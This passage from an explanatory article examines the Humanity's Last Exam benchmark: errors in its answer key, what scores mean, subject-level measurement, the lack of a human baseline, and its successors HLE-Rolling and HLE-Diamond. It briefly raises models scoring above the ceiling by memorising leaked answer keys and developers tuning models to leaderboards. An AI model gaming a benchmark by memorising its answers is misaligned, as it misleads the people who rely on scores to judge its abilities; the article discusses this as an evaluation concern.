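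Errors in mathematics are easier to settle. One answer gave a general formula in *n* for the size of a geometric object, and the team showed that the formula was wrong by working out the size for the first few values of *n*.

They had much less success with physics. Fewer than 30% of the physics answers outside the unchanged group were clearly valid, and most of the rest were uncertain. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) made more progress in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They needed reliable physics questions for an experiment on how well AI models check each other's reasoning, so they closely reviewed 99 from HLE. They found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible, and reported the errors to the organisers. Yeadon, the lead author, is also listed as a contributor to HLE.

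They dropped another 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions. Three described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to give a single answer. Another used Basquin's law, which relates the strength of a repeated load to the number of cycles a material can survive. The official answer assumes a maximum of 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could get the physics right and still be marked wrong.

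Together, the wrong answers and dropped questions make up about a quarter of the 99. The team chose text-only, exact-match questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the result may not apply to the rest of HLE's physics. Still, most of the official answers held up, which suggests that many of the questions Zhai and colleagues left as uncertain are fine.

### What errors do to a score

If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. More generally, if a share *e* of the answers is wrong and a model never happens to match them, then

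$$\text{score}=a\,(1-e)$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy on the questions with correct answers. With *e* at 15%, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 60.9% would mean that it got about 72% of those questions right. At 10% the figure would be 68%, and at 20% it would be 76%.

These errors mattered less when scores were low. When o1 scored 8%, it missed 92 points, and wrong answers in the key would account for at most 15 of them, or about a sixth. Fable 5.1 missed 39 points, so the same 15 would be more than a third. Anyone who studies a leading model's remaining failures to learn what it can't do will spend much of their time on questions it may have answered correctly. This is a good reason to use a cleaner set, such as HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted for its main index in October.

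A model could score above the ceiling by guessing what the writer of a vague question meant, or by repeating the writer's mistake, as web-searching tools do with the ampule question. It may also have memorised the answer key. If a model ever scored well above 85% on the original questions, the first thing to check would be whether it had been exposed to the answers.

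## What a score tells people who track AI progress

A perfect answer key would make HLE scores more accurate, but people who follow AI progress also need to know what the exam measures. They mostly see its score in a table, next to scores from other tests.

### Who uses HLE

Developers publish HLE scores when they launch new models, and Scale AI's leaderboard has 55 entries. In 2025, Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, described HLE as one of the more challenging benchmarks that researchers had developed because popular ones were saturated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes HLE in its benchmark hub.

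The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score. Since 27 October 2026, HLE-Diamond, the smaller revised version of HLE, has made up 10% of it. A ten-point lead on HLE-Diamond therefore adds one point to a model's lead on the index.

This can matter when models are close. In the results Artificial Analysis published that day, Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, and about 0.4 points of the difference came from its four-point lead on HLE-Diamond. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Opus 5.5, and about 3 of those points came from HLE-Diamond.

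Researchers also use HLE to test new methods. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model make five attempts at each of 500 text-only questions, then review and revise its solutions. The share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 39.4% to 43.2%, a gain of 19 questions. Because the model and the questions stayed the same, this comparison is fairer than most comparisons between developers' launch tables.

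### The case for a common reference point

Phan and colleagues argued that HLE gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point for assessing what AI can do. It covers many subjects, and because a computer can mark the answers, anyone can run the same test on a new model at low cost.

The exam has worked fairly well as a measure of AI progress. The public questions have stayed the same since April 2025, and Scale AI gives every model the same instructions and uses the same judge. Scores on its list range from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 54.8% for the top model. A policymaker with no technical background can see that models went from failing nearly every question to answering more than half correctly. MMLU could not have shown that change because models were already scoring near its maximum.

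The range of subjects is less useful than it looks. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether scores in HLE's eight subject groups measure different abilities. They gave the text-only multiple-choice questions to 29 models and analysed the results with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. Their version uses this formula:

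$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

Sharma and colleagues found almost no sign that subjects such as chemistry test separate abilities. If chemistry were a separate ability, a model that did better on one chemistry question than its overall ability predicts would tend to do better on other chemistry questions too. But after they allowed for overall ability, results on two questions from the same subject were hardly more closely related than results on two questions from different subjects. The difference was 0.016 standard deviations.

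A high chemistry score therefore mostly shows that a model is strong in general. However, the study covers less than a quarter of the exam, and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions could hide some real differences. Large gaps may still mean something, such as o3-mini's big lead over DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics in the first results, but small differences between a model's subject scores are best ignored.

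Sharma and colleagues also found that these questions may not separate the strongest models well. Under the formula, a question is most informative about models with a roughly even chance of answering it correctly, and tells us little about models that are almost certain to get it right or wrong.

### Research, obscure facts and real work

The organisers said from the start that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it has an answer, while HLE gives models questions that its contributors have already chosen and answered.

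A middling score doesn't rule out research ability either. By November 2026, Kelly and eight colleagues at Google could cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cited a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The best published HLE scores without tools were still around 60% at the time. Anyone using HLE to predict when AI would contribute to major open problems would probably have expected it later.

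Another complaint is that HLE rewards knowledge of obscure facts. This is partly true, and the organisers' instructions to reviewers allowed trivia. Yeadon and colleagues started with 144 text-only, exact-match physics questions for their experiment, then removed 45, nearly a third, that did not require several steps of physical reasoning. Some of these asked for the exponents on particular terms in little-known theories.

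Specialists often rely on obscure facts, but a model can learn more of them from a larger body of training text without getting better at reasoning. Two models with the same overall score may therefore have quite different strengths.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) made a broader criticism in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, an article republished by the University of Sydney. They argued that an AI model's score measures only its performance on the test itself, whereas a student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer because the understanding the exam requires carries over to the job. They added that developers optimise their models for leaderboards, so higher scores may just mean better exam preparation.

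The October index results give some evidence that exam scores are related to performance on other work. Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond and also came first on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. That test is private, so developers could not have trained their models on its tasks.

The connection is loose, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind Opus 5.5, but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done on a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra was 4 points behind Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond but beat it by 11 points on a set of research-level physics problems.

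Riemer and Peter are therefore right to advise people to test models on the work they need done. They note that an HLE score is almost no help in choosing a model for writing or customer service. But they also describe discussion of superintelligence as science fiction, which doesn't follow from their argument, because the limits of an exam can't show what future models will be unable to do.

### The missing human score

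Phan and colleagues did not report a human score for HLE. It would be hard to measure, because the exam covers more than a hundred subjects and nobody is an expert in all of them. A mathematician who solved half the mathematics questions and nothing else would score about 20%.

A panel with a specialist for every question would do much better, but how much better is unknown. Tang and colleagues state that human experts average more than 90% on HLE, but this figure is not a reliable human baseline because they cite no source and describe no test of human experts. In the same passage, they say that most models score below 10%, although every model and system in their own results table scores at least 17%.

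An average above 90% also fits poorly with the expert disagreement rate of about 15% in the organisers' audit. Even if many of those disputes don't affect the answer, reaching that average would require near-perfect accuracy on the other questions.

Models that answer more than half of the questions correctly almost certainly outscore any individual person working unaided. Nobody knows whether they would also beat a panel of specialists, and the only way to find out is to test such a panel.

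### Humanity's First Exam

People also learn little from HLE scores about how reliably a model does easy tasks. Kelly's team designed Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, to measure this. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

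The team wrote new questions that people can answer without special expertise and that would make a model's failure look absurd. They tried each question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variations.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But when every attempt across a family had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

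Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a company that wants to automate a task with many steps, since one mistake can spoil the whole job.

Weaker models were far less consistent. Of the 12 models the team highlighted, the least reliable got every attempt right in only 18.6% of families, although it got at least one right in nearly all of them.

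These failure rates of 2% to 4% probably overstate how often leading models fail at simple tasks in general, because the team chose questions that had already caused a failure, much as HLE's organisers did. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but few HLE questions have an image, and many published HLE scores leave those questions out.

Consistency is a problem on HLE as well. In the first set of solutions from Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model answered 197 of the 500 questions correctly at least once, but only 16 correctly on all five attempts. The model, Huawei's OpenPangu, is well behind the current leaders, which are probably more consistent. Still, a score of 50% from one attempt per question could come from a model that always answers the same half correctly, or from one that has an even chance on every question. The first would be much easier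 to rely on, once a user knew which half it could answer.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers have made two successors to the original exam. One is HLE-Rolling, which they keep updating. The Center for AI Safety released the latest edition on 17 September 2026. Over the previous year, the organisers had corrected questions using their own checks and advice from outside experts, and had replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set.

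Scale AI describes HLE-Rolling as a way for researchers to move on from the original exam when frontier models reach its "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the exam prevent scores from rising much further. Scale AI's main leaderboard still uses the original 2,500 questions.

An exam that changes can stay useful for longer, but its scores are harder to compare. Fixing a wrong answer key tends to raise scores, while replacing an easy question with a hard one lowers them, so a model's score could rise or fall even if the model stays the same. Reports of HLE-Rolling scores should therefore give the date of the edition. Moving held-out questions into the public exam also leaves fewer private ones for detecting memorisation.

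HLE-Diamond also comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis calls it a "refined" version of HLE, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the organisers chose the questions or give any other reason for retiring the original. The errors in the original answer key are a likely reason, since they matter more as scores rise.

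Claude Opus 5.5 led the first published HLE-Diamond results with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Fable 5.1's score is close to the 60.9% Anthropic reported on the original HLE. This is a little surprising, because models scored higher on HLE-Verified's corrected questions. The organisers may have kept harder questions or changed the balance of subjects. Differences in testing could also have affected the scores, so they don't show whether HLE-Diamond is harder overall.

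The split between reasoning and knowledge is probably more useful than HLE's subject groups. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra only 50%. Opus 5.5's lead therefore came entirely from knowing more facts, which matters less to someone who plans to give the model a search engine.

Each half has 500 questions, so the eight-point gap in knowledge scores is larger than chance would usually produce. The four-point gap in overall scores is close to the smallest that 1,000 questions can detect. HLE-Diamond has cleaner questions than the original, but fewer of them, so its margin of error is wider.

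Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once per model, without tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% under these conditions, far below the 70.0% that Moonshot reported for it on the original exam with tools. The questions also differ, so tools may not explain the whole gap. A reader who saw only the 70.0% could easily think that Kimi was ahead of Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis lists the new version, HLE-Diamond, among the tests in the index that are not private, so its questions and answers could end up in training data just as the original ones could. Tests with private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index.
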